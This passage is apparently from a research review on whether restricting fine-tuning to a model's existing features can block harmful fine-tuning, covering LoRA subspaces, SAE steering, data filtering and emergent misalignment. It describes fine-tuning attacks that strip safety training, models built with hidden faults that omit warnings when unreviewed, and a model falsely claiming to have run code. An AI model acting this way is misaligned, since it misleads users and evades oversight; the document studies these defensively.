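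LLaMA2-7B models trained on code or maths had intruder dimensions after LoRA fine-tuning at ranks up to 256, but almost none after full fine-tuning. The intruders don't seem necessary for learning, since both methods reached similar accuracy on RoBERTa, a smaller language model. The number of intruders was closely related to how much a model forgot, but not to its accuracy on the new task. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on maths, reducing the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by only 0.1%.

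An intruder dimension isn't necessarily a new feature. In 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture of only the 4,096 original directions has a cosine similarity of 1/64 with each of them. The test also compares the new direction with the matrix's own output directions rather than with an SAE dictionary, so an adapter that writes along a single permitted SAE feature would obey the restriction but could still create an intruder dimension. The absence of intruder dimensions doesn't show that full fine-tuning stays within a small set of old features either, because many small changes to a matrix can write outside the permitted span.

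### How the same update can look both old and new

These measurements can give conflicting results for the same update. For example, suppose every activation contains a fixed part of length 100, which the SAE stores as its constant b_dec, plus one active feature of strength 20. Fine-tuning then adds 2 units along each of 100 other old features. All these directions are perpendicular to each other, so the added vector has length √(100 × 2²) = 20.

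| What researchers compare | Result | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activations before and after | Cosine similarity √(10,400/10,800) ≈ 0.98 | Almost unchanged |
| SAE feature strengths before and after | Cosine similarity 20/√800 ≈ 0.71 | Very different |
| The added vector and each old feature | Cosine similarity 2/20 = 0.1 | New |
| Output directions of the old and new weights | Possibly an intruder dimension | New |

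Because the 100 features always rise together, an SAE trained on the change could represent them most sparsely with a single new feature, which would resemble none of the old ones. But the whole update lies in the span of those 100 old features, so a provider who permitted them would allow all of it.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports experiments on Gemma 3 1B IT, a small Google model already trained for chat. After full fine-tuning on 2,000 safety examples, the model's activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.980 with the original ones, while the strengths of their sparse autoencoder (SAE) features had a similarity of 0.707. The gap was largest for a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, with similarities of 0.960 for activations and 0.557 for feature strengths.

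Real activations may produce these numbers differently. The dictionary behind these results has 262,144 features, so a slight shift in activations could turn one feature off and a near-copy on, changing the feature strengths a lot without adding a new concept. In any case, the SAE measures only old features, so a low similarity between feature strengths isn't evidence of new ones.

The number of directions the change occupies is more useful for designing a restriction. On the sentence task, the largest single direction accounted for 79% of the variation in the change at layer 7, but only 33% at layer 22. Allowing only a few directions might therefore be enough in early layers but not in later ones.

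Providers may also find it hard to choose the permitted features by their labels. A language model labelled some of the features that the main changes switched on or off. At layer 22, it classed 4 of the 10 features sampled from the sentence task as code features, though the task involved no programming. The sample is small, but a provider who permitted only features with relevant labels might exclude some that training would normally use.

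### New connections between old features

Reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they seem a likely place to find new features. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared two such models with the models they were trained from. The researchers trained sparse networks, called transcoder adapters, to run beside the original feed-forward blocks and reproduce the changes that reasoning training had made to those blocks.

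A language model classified 48% of the features in the 7-billion-parameter model's adapter as ordinary language features and 37% as related to maths, science or code. Only about 9% seemed directly related to the distinctive behaviour of reasoning models.

Hu and colleagues then traced one such behaviour, writing "Wait" and reconsidering an answer. It depended on about 5,600 of the adapter's 229,000 features. Removing them reduced the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of answers, but accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks. In the cases they traced, the features that promoted "Wait" got most of their input from the original model's computation and very little from other adapter features.

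So reasoning training seems to have connected the model's existing representations to words it could already produce. A write-side restriction would allow this if it permitted the directions that promote those words.

This explains hesitation better than it explains the model's gains in accuracy, which depended on many other features. Hu and colleagues also can't tell whether the representations behind each adapter feature were old or new. Their method shows where the feed-forward computation changed, but training also changed the attention layers, which the adapters don't describe.

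### Can fine-tuning learn a direction that pretraining missed?

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove that it can, at least in a simple network. The network computes

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁ · x) + a₂ ReLU(w₂ · x) + …,

where neuron i responds to the input direction wᵢ, and aᵢ sets how much it adds to the output. The task depends on m + 1 directions. Pretraining has found m of them exactly and left one spare neuron, whose weights are tiny and point in a random direction.

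Fine-tuning then updates the output weights a much faster than the input directions w. The rate at which a neuron turns is proportional to 1/‖w‖², so the tiny spare neuron turns quickly while the old ones hardly move. Let w be the spare neuron's direction and w* the missing one, both scaled to length 1. With high probability,

w · w* ≥ 1 − e^(−c(t − Cm)) for every time t ≥ Cm,

where c and C are constants. After a delay proportional to m, the spare neuron therefore converges on the missing direction.

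The proof requires the number of input dimensions d to be at least proportional to m², and the number of training examples to be at least proportional to d. The number of examples doesn't depend on how many directions the network already knows, whereas learning all m + 1 directions from scratch would take at least on the order of m × d examples. So in this setting, pretraining reduces the number of examples needed to learn a new feature, which could help an attacker with little data as much as it could help a customer.

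The theorem also assumes random Gaussian inputs and perpendicular directions, and it applies in the limit where the spare neuron's initial weights shrink to zero. Boursier and Flammarion relaxed some of these assumptions in a simulation with 20 known directions, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples. Two-speed training still performed well and barely changed the old directions. Training only the output weights left a substantial error, because no adjustment to the old neurons' outputs can replace the missing one.

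The new feature in this theorem is a direction the network reads, so a write-side rule that leaves the input weights w free wouldn't prevent it. Restricting the neurons to reading the m old directions would prevent it, because the missing direction is perpendicular to all of them. Freezing w would also work, since only the output weights could then change. In this network, a restriction can rule out a new capability only if it controls what the neurons read.

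The same is harder to say of a language model, which has many thousands of neurons that might together approximate a missing direction. How well they could do so depends on the task. *Sparse Fine-Tuning of Transformers for Generative Tasks* (2025) includes a small test with a model pretrained on low-frequency signals and fine-tuned on high-frequency ones. The model adapted well when training could change its dictionary directions but not their strengths. Changing only the strengths would not have been enough, because low-frequency waves can't add up to a high-frequency one. A restriction to old features would be most effective against harmful skills that, similarly, can't be built by combining the features a model already has.

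## How much can a model learn inside the restriction?

If a provider restricts fine-tuning to too few directions, or chooses them badly, the model can't learn the customer's task. But directions that are sufficient for that task may also let the model learn something harmful. Experiments on harmless tasks give some idea of how tight a restriction can be before training stops working.

### Training inside directions chosen in advance

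Sato and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their adapters have the form UCA, where U is frozen and contains the permitted directions. They chose U before training in two ways: at random, and from the principal components of the frozen model's activations on the training examples.

They trained adapters on 1,024 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and tested them on up to 256 others. The adapters covered three matrices in each of the last four layers, and each result is an average over two random seeds.

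They also ran a projection test, which needs no further training. It starts from an adapter that ordinary LoRA has already trained without a restriction, and splits its write matrix B in two:

B = UUᵀB + (I − UUᵀ)B.

The first part lies inside the span of U, and the second lies outside it. Running the model with only one part at a time shows which part produces the benefit.

| GSM8K accuracy | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
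|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32% | 48% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 61% | 62% |
| Only the part of that update inside the principal components | 31% | 51% |
| Only the part outside them | 61% | 64% |
| Trained inside the principal components from the start | 27% | 50% |
| Trained inside random directions from the start | 32% | 50% |

On Qwen, the principal components held only 0.8% of the update's squared size, and deleting that part made no difference. Training only within those components didn't help either. The score fell from 32% to 27%, while ordinary LoRA raised it to 61%. With so few questions, the drop could be chance, but the gap between 27% and 61% is far too large for that. The gap is smaller on Llama, where ordinary LoRA gained only 14 points.

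The restricted Qwen adapters had about as many trainable parameters as the unrestricted ones (972,352 and 967,680), but they could change the model in only a few directions. The random directions held 0.6% of the Qwen update, about the share expected from 12 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, so U probably had only about 12 directions per matrix. A provider would normally permit many more.

These directions are also principal components, not SAE features. When Kowsar and colleagues restricted CLIP to 128 SAE features, it lost less than two points of accuracy on each new task.

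Even principal components sometimes work well, but the results vary by model. On MathQA, a multiple-choice maths test, restricting fine-tuning to them raised Llama's score from 37% to 46%, compared with 47% for ordinary LoRA. It raised Qwen's score from 11% to only 18%, compared with 50% for ordinary LoRA.

### Directions learned from the task

Sato and colleagues got much better results by letting ordinary LoRA choose the directions. They trained an unrestricted adapter for a while, froze the span of its write directions as U, and continued training within that span. Qwen then reached 57% on GSM8K and Llama reached 64%. Qwen still reached 55% when they kept only two of the learned directions per matrix, or 24 in total.

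In a separate set of runs, freezing the directions after 100 steps left Qwen at 31%, and freezing them after 300 steps left it at 53%.

This recipe does not protect against poisoned data, because the first phase is unrestricted and the poisoned examples would influence which directions are learned. A provider could learn the directions from its own clean data instead, but that data would need to be close to the customer's task. When Sato and colleagues moved a partly trained Qwen adapter into directions learned on a different task, the adapter finished at 30%, no better than with random directions. That comparison is a little unfair, since the move deletes most of what the adapter has learned. Polly's pools of trusted adapters, which matched ordinary LoRA on clean data, may be a more practical source.

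A write-side rule may also have to exclude from training the matrix that contains the most useful direction. In Qwen's GSM8K adapter, the most important single direction was in a layer 30 query matrix, and removing it lowered accuracy by 14 points. A provider who froze the query matrices to make the guarantee hold would lose that direction.

### Turning existing features up and down

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, trained models using SAE features directly. Their method, Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), freezes the model and its SAE and trains only an adapter at layer 12, which turns SAE features up or down.

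The SAE converts the activation x into feature strengths f. The adapter reads the same x and computes a proposed change for every feature:

u = W_a x + b_a.

If the proposed change to a feature is smaller than a learned threshold τ, the adapter leaves that feature alone. Otherwise it moves the change towards zero by τ, which gives the final change v. The new activation is then

f′ = ReLU(f + v), x_new = x + W_dec(f′ − f).

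The reconstruction error passes through unchanged. The ReLU keeps feature strengths from going below zero, so training can't subtract a feature that is already off, a change the SAE would not detect.

The restriction is loose in other respects. For Gemma-2-2B, W_a has 65,536 × 2,304 entries, or about 151 million trainable parameters. The adapter can use any feature in the dictionary, and together those features span the whole activation space. A training penalty on v reduces the number of features changed to about 95 per token in the 2-billion-parameter model and 58 in the 9-billion-parameter model. But the adapter can change different features for each token, so FSRL makes the changes easier to interpret without confining them to a chosen subspace.

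Ferrao and colleagues prove that a simplified FSRL adapter acts like a low-rank update to later weight matrices, of rank no higher than the number of features it changes. The same update applies only across inputs where the adapter changes the same features. They use this result to argue that FSRL could in principle express what LoRA can, although the theorem they rely on may require adapting every layer.

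### What FSRL learned from preference data

The training data were pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The loss falls as the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer rises relative to that of the rejected one. Ferrao and colleagues compared FSRL with full fine-tuning with the same kind of loss, using a public checkpoint for the larger model. They also measured accuracy on GSM8K and how often another language model chose the trained models' answers over a reference model's on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests.

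| Model and training | Preference loss | GSM8K | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, original chat model | 6.99 | 53.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, full fine-tuning | 2.19 | 4.4% | not reported |
| Gemma-2-2B, FSRL | 2.58 | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, FSRL without style features | 3.90 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, original chat model | 6.09 | 75.7% | 34.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, full fine-tuning | 2.74 | 77.8% | not reported |
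| Gemma-2-9B, FSRL | 2.46 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, FSRL without style features | 2.62 | 18.6% | 5.6% |

On the smaller model, FSRL used one layer and only existing features, yet achieved 92% of the loss reduction from full fine-tuning. Adding one fixed vector to every token lowered the loss only to 5.39, so much of FSRL's benefit came from responding differently to different inputs.

The adapter had learned mostly to change how answers looked. Ferrao and colleagues had a language model sort the features by label. "Alignment" features covered concepts such as honesty and safety, and "style" features covered punctuation, lists and the like. Switching off the adapter's changes to style features raised the smaller model's loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while switching off its changes to alignment features raised it only to 2.63. The larger model showed the same pattern less strongly. The labels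 are rough, but style features still mattered more per feature after a pessimistic correction for sorting errors.

The adapter also badly damaged the models, even though training was restricted to existing features. Some answers ran words together without spaces, and the larger model no longer solved any GSM8K problems. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that training pushed style features to extreme strengths, since this loss has no penalty for moving far from the original model. The damage may depend a lot on the details of the setup, though. An earlier version for the smaller model, with a different SAE and without the ReLU on f + v, reached a similar loss of 2.60 but still solved 44% of GSM8K problems.

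The runs without style features are the most relevant to a defence, because they exclude the features that the first adapter relied on. The larger model still achieved 96% of FSRL's original loss reduction by using other features, and the smaller one achieved 70%. As in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, forbidding the features that training uses may just lead it to use others.

A tighter design trains only one multiplier sᵢ per feature, so that f′ᵢ = sᵢfᵢ. This is the simplest form of interpretable sparse autoencoder representation fine-tuning (ISaeRFT), which so far exists as an early prototype. A feature that is off stays off, because any multiple of zero is zero. Training therefore can't make an existing feature respond to new inputs at that layer, as it can under FSRL or a write-side restriction. In the prototype, a preference loss fell noticeably within 20 steps, but the developer had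 yet to test the method on useful tasks.

ISaeRFT borrows its multipliers from IA3, an older method that scales a model's ordinary activations. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) found IA3 largely ineffective at making models unsafe, even with 390 examples, while 13 examples were enough with LoRA for every model tested except Gemma 2. This is encouraging, but IA3 doesn't use SAE features, and a model that learns little from harmful data this way may also learn little from useful data. Multipliers could still make a model unsafe by setting the features behind refusal to zero.

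### Training a handful of numbers

Some researchers have restricted the number of trainable parameters far more severely. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, wrote the model's full list of weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is the pretrained weights, P is a fixed random projection and training sets only the short vector z. They then looked for the shortest z that reached 90% of the score from full fine-tuning, and called its length the task's intrinsic dimension.

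Training only 207 numbers was enough for RoBERTa-Large, which has roughly 355 million parameters, to learn to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases. The older and smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608. Larger models generally needed fewer numbers, harder tasks needed more, and the count fell as pretraining went on. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret this count as the length of the shortest description of a task, given what the model already knows.

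The 90% target is easier to reach than it sounds. About two-thirds of the sentence pairs in this dataset are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" scores about 67%. If full fine-tuning scores 85%, the target is 76.5%, which is only about 10 points higher.

Each number in z changes weights throughout the model in a random pattern, so even a single number can produce changes in every direction of the residual stream, depending on the input. A write-side restriction, by contrast, allows perhaps a million trainable numbers but limits their changes to a few directions.

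Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) limited both the directions an update can use and the number of values trained in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, finds the two strongest output directions of each frozen weight matrix and the matching input directions. The update can read only from those input directions and write only to those output directions, and training sets a few numbers that control how it mixes them. Many matrices share the same numbers, so the total number of trained values can be very small.

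Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers (26 bytes). Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate written answers, reached only 83% with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation forces the model to absorb many irrelevant details, while a reward carries much less information, nearly all of it useful.

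Twenty-six bytes can't hold a method for solving word problems, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may have changed mainly its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Some of the gain may be more superficial still, because the same model scores 88% on GSM8K before training in another of their comparisons, which uses a different setup. On six maths benchmarks in that comparison, training 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, and full training raised it to 55.2%.

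Other model families respond less. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) found that training four or fewer numbers with TinyLoRA changed the scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B by at most 1.9 points on the main maths tests. Rank-32 LoRA raised both models' GSM8K scores by about 19 points, so the models could improve, but apparently not along the particular few directions available to TinyLoRA. The response also depends on model size. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 worked examples of reasoning substantially improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, while versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse.

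### Why a small update can still do harm

*Bits That Count* finds that when a model already has an ability, a few bits of information from a single example can be enough to unlock much of its performance. Harmful abilities could be unlocked in the same way.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used this effect to look for bad behaviour. They fine-tuned a model on blatant examples of some behaviour while updating only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. They then divided the model's score for that behaviour by its score when they updated all the trainable parameters. A high ratio suggests that the model already had the behaviour.

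One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made this model claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues updated 5% of the adapter's parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two.

They also built models with hidden faults. One version of Qwen3-8B left out warnings about clear dangers, but only when its instructions said that nobody would review its answers. They then trained it on 450 examples without those instructions, again updating only 5% of the parameters, and it left out warnings much more generally. In four of five such models, updating 5% of the parameters brought out the hidden fault about as strongly as updating all of them.

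The results for Gemma-3-27B cast the most doubt on using the restriction as a defence. This model sometimes writes as if it were in distress during long conversations. Updating 5% of the adapter's parameters was enough to elicit this behaviour, but teaching the model to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in nearly every sentence, took at least 25%. A 5% limit would therefore have blocked both harmless customisations while allowing the unwanted behaviour.

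Gemma can presumably already write Greek and talk about birds, so the method seems to detect what a model tends to do more than what it can do. The method restricts a random set of parameters, and a provider who chose the permitted directions carefully might do better. But simply making an update smaller seems to favour whatever the model already tends to do, good or bad.

### Why the results differ so much

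Two of these studies used the same model and benchmark and got nearly opposite results. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned nothing useful for GSM8K when it was trained with about a million parameters confined to principal components. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, training 16 parameters raised its score from 76% to 81%.

The choice of subspace probably explains part of this, because TinyLoRA writes along each matrix's strongest output directions, which may have much more influence on the model's answers. TinyLoRA also adapts every layer, while Sato and colleagues adapted only the last four, so few layers remained to act on the change. FSRL adapts just one layer, and the choice of layer affected the result. Of the four depths that Ferrao and colleagues tried in the smaller model, layer 12 gave the lowest loss. The training methods differ as well, so we can't say how much each factor contributes.

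A bigger problem is that the same Qwen model, before fine-tuning, scored 32% in one study and 76% in the other, so Sato and colleagues' prompts or scoring must have greatly understated its ability. Ordinary LoRA may therefore have raised the score to 61% mostly by teaching the model to answer in the expected form. If so, the principal components prevented the model from showing an ability it already had.

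Whether a restriction blocks elicitation therefore depends on the directions it allows, and training 13 numbers can be enough to elicit an ability if those directions are right. Maths problems are a poor test of whether restricted fine-tuning can also teach a model an ability it lacks, because these models had seen a great deal of maths before fine-tuning.

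## Do harmful fine-tuning attacks teach the model anything new?

An attacker who wants lock-picking instructions from a safety-trained model only has to remove its refusal if the model has already learned how to pick locks. This is elicitation. If its earlier training didn't cover locks, the attacker has to supply that knowledge in the fine-tuning data, which is acquisition.

The restriction is much less likely to work against elicitation, because a good dictionary already contains every feature the attack needs. The provider can only keep the features behind refusal off the permitted list and hope that training doesn't affect them indirectly. The restriction could in principle do more against acquisition, because the model may lack some of the features the new skill requires.

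### Why most attacks look like elicitation

Fine-tuning attacks need very little data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the best earlier safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning failed within dozens or hundreds of fine-tuning examples. A hundred examples can't contain the answers to every harmful question the model becomes willing to answer, so most of those answers must come from earlier training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) makes the more general claim that pretraining gives a model its abilities more or less indiscriminately, and later training brings them out in a usable form.

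O'Brien and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, using biology questions that serve as fairly harmless stand-ins for bioweapons knowledge. They suppressed this knowledge in a model that could answer many of the questions, using circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Then they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to the subject, and the suppressed knowledge quickly came back. The same training didn't help models that had seen little or none of the material in pretraining. Since the articles didn't teach those models the material, the first model's knowledge must have survived the suppression.

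### Does safety have directions of its own?

If most attacks only undo safety training, a provider might try to find the directions that carry safety and keep training away from them. Ponkshe tested whether such directions exist in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters.

The study subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its safety-trained version and ranked the directions of the difference by size. It then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, and kept only the part of each update that lay along the top-ranked directions. It measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K, and harm by having another language model rate answers to dangerous requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

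The top-ranked directions held about the same share of the harmful update as of the maths update, which suggests they aren't specific to safety. For both updates, keeping the part along these directions changed behaviour more than keeping an equally large part along random ones. Any kind of training seems to be unusually effective along these directions.

When a fifth of the training data was harmful, projection reduced both the harm and the benefit of training. On Qwen2.5-3B, unrestricted training raised maths accuracy from 61% to 73% and the harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99. A projection that let through half of the directions gave 65% and 1.69, which removed two-thirds of the accuracy gain and a little over half of the increase in harmfulness.

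Ponkshe also compared the main directions of different updates. The update from harmful training overlapped more with the update from maths training than with the reversal of safety training. Activations did not separate harmful content from maths any more clearly. In some models, the activations for one set of harmful prompts overlapped more with those for maths prompts than with those for another harmful set.

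These overlap scores give most weight to large directions, though. If the activations on harmful and harmless prompts each have 100 main directions and share 99 of them, the score is 0.99, even if the remaining direction controls refusal. So the results don't contradict the experiments in which removing a single direction eliminated most refusals.

The overlap between useful and harmful training matters more to a provider. If both use largely the same directions, a permitted list chosen for a customer's task will also include many that an attacker could use. Ponkshe's directions come from weight differences. A list of SAE features might separate useful from harmful training better, but the study gives no particular reason to expect that.

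### Emergent misalignment through existing features

Evidence from inside the models suggests that emergent misalignment does not involve learning anything new, although it looks more like acquisition because the model starts doing things that its training examples never showed.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice or insecure code and found the 1,000 features whose activation rose most. From these they selected ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Turning one up could make the original model misaligned, and turning it down could reduce misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

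The strongest feature, called toxic persona, responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Several others respond to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters during pretraining, some of them bad. A bad character is more likely to give wrong advice about car repairs, so training on such advice strengthens that character, and the model also takes on the character's other behaviour.

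Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced misalignment. Since a reward carries so little information, it seems unlikely to teach a model a new personality. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned, 35 training steps, each on four examples of secure code, lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity. But most of the features that changed strongly had no obvious connection to alignment, so the personas may be only part of what training changed.

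Directions for such personas can form very early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent traits such as evil or sycophancy in the open model OLMo-3-7B. The directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and adding them to the finished chat model's activations still changed its behaviour.

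Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether directions found in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning could cause misalignment. The model processed the same answer twice, after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations had to come from how the model represented the speaker. Adding directions taken from these differences to the original model's activations raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same size had no such effect.

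Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice. Removing the directions from its activations throughout training cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may have removed more than a misaligned persona. Blocking the same directions in the weight gradients barely changed misalignment (26.6% compared with 26.7%). Both methods blocked a few directions and left the rest open, which is the reverse of a permitted list. All the results come from one model.

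Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't seem to need features that the model lacks, so permitting only existing features doesn't rule it out.

### How much training does it take to put knowledge back?

To study how a model acquires new knowledge, researchers must be sure that it lacked that knowledge to begin with. They can train two models from scratch that differ mainly in whether the pretraining data cover the subject.

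O'Brien and colleagues did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed the 8–9% of documents that contained certain biology terms. The filtered model did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but scored at about chance on the harder version of the biology test. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, about 0.06% as many as in pretraining. They describe the models as resistant to this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after pretraining.

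Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run still costs only about $50 in computing. They found similarly low costs for models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made their largest model worse at predicting them, but fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 or less. The data may be a bigger obstacle than the computing, since O'Brien and colleagues report that the datasets and tests from which they took their biology text cost over $200,000 to make.

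Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made the knowledge harder to put back. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of the pretraining data. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they also took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size:

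| Method | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.12 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 million | 1.58 million | 2.09 million |

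At the largest model size, suppression multiplied the training needed by about 20, to 2 million tokens, which is still a small dataset. With document filtering alone, the model needed only about as much text as a novel contains.

That last figure weakens the argument from small datasets, because a filtered model can also catch up quickly. But some of the catching up may involve little new medical knowledge. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and layout, and the filter probably missed some medical text. This may partly explain why the figures are so much lower than those of O'Brien and colleagues, who tested factual knowledge.

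### Why filtered models are the right test

Experiments on the restriction are hard to interpret when they use an ordinary model. If the model gives more dangerous answers after restricted fine-tuning, it may already have contained the information. If it doesn't, the restriction may only have stopped it from answering in the expected form, as probably happened when Sato and colleagues confined Qwen to principal components.

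Comparing a filtered model with its unfiltered twin can distinguish these possibilities. A researcher would build the dictionary from the filtered model, choose a support without using the missing subject, and fine-tune the model on that subject with and without the restriction. If the model learned the subject only without the restriction, then the restriction would have blocked either learning or the display of knowledge. Testing the unfiltered twin under a similar restriction would show which. The researcher should also filter out a harmless subject and try to teach it, since a restriction that blocks all new facts would be of little use to customers.

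None of these filtering studies tried a write-side restriction, but some of their results suggest what it might do. Rathi and Radford removed medical tokens from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest scored near chance on two medical exams, and an unfiltered model could have predicted medical text equally well with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Yet a simple classifier could identify medical tokens from a filtered model's activations almost as well as from an unfiltered model's, but the filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

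A filtered model's dictionary might contain a general medical feature but lack some of the finer ones. Restricting fine-tuning to that dictionary could make the finer distinctions harder to learn. It would do less to stop the model from learning facts that connect concepts it already has, such as a drug's name and a dose.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models also did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Evidently they could represent and use the information, and lacked only a stored copy of it. Even a single restricted matrix seems able to store a short passage. This is a reason to doubt that the restriction would reliably block acquisition, though only the experiment could settle the question.

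### What should researchers measure?

Refusal rates can't show whether harmful fine-tuning teaches a model anything new, because they only measure whether it complies. A model may refuse a question it could answer correctly, or comply with a made-up answer. O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge, which requires precise facts, from propensities such as toxicity or a tendency to comply, which don't. They suspect that filtering can durably prevent the knowledge but not the propensities.

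The usual scores can mislead even as measures of safety, because an automated judge may score a loss of ability as a loss of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on harmless tasks and then gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts. One task was a multiple-choice science test that required single-letter answers. After training on it, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model often answered the unsafe prompts with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these replies as unsafe. The harmfulness score of the most accurate version rose from 27% to 49%.

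The results also depended on the test. After training on maths problems, one Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another. For the smallest model, the rates of compliance and harmful answers often moved in opposite directions during training.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting how coherent the answers are, and choosing training settings by how well the model learns its task. Otherwise a defence can look good just because it stops the model from learning the task. They tested SafeLoRA, which projects finished adapters onto directions from safety training, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on maths. The safest version cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5%, but accuracy fell from 68% to 50%. Another version kept nearly all the accuracy and gave 3.2% harmful answers.

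Detecting acquisition also requires questions with known answers that a model can't guess. On the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, they measured the probability the model assigned to each option separately, without showing it the options together. Small models may stay near chance on such questions even while learning, so Glarou and Jaggi also tracked the probability of the correct answer, which can rise before the model starts choosing it.

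The questions should cover facts that the model lacked before fine-tuning, and some should require knowledge beyond the exact sentences in the training data, to distinguish understanding from recitation. The most informative result is a curve of how the score rises with the amount of training, with the unfiltered twin's score as the target. Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate and schedule that broke each model fastest. To give the attacker a fair chance, the experiment should tune these settings for the restricted model too, since settings that work well for ordinary LoRA may work badly for it.

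Such a test still measures only knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a real biological threat may also require abilities such as using tools and interpreting images, which their questions don't cover.

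## What happened when harmful or poisoned data were trained under a weight restriction?

Polly reports the clearest success so far. It used Flan-T5-Large, a small instruction-following model from Google, and 196 published LoRA adapters that other people had trained for that model. Most of the poisoned training failed when every new adapter had to be a blend of those 196. The experiment did not involve an SAE or a chat model.

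### Blends of trusted adapters

An adapter is a long list of numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The affine span of a set of points contains every weighted sum of them whose weights add up to 1. Two points span a line and three usually span a plane, so 196 adapters span at most 195 dimensions. Polly estimated a subspace of this kind and trained only 128 coordinates in it:

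adapter = a₀ + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z₁₂₈v₁₂₈.

Here a₀ is a fixed point in the span, the v's are fixed directions, and training sets only the z's.

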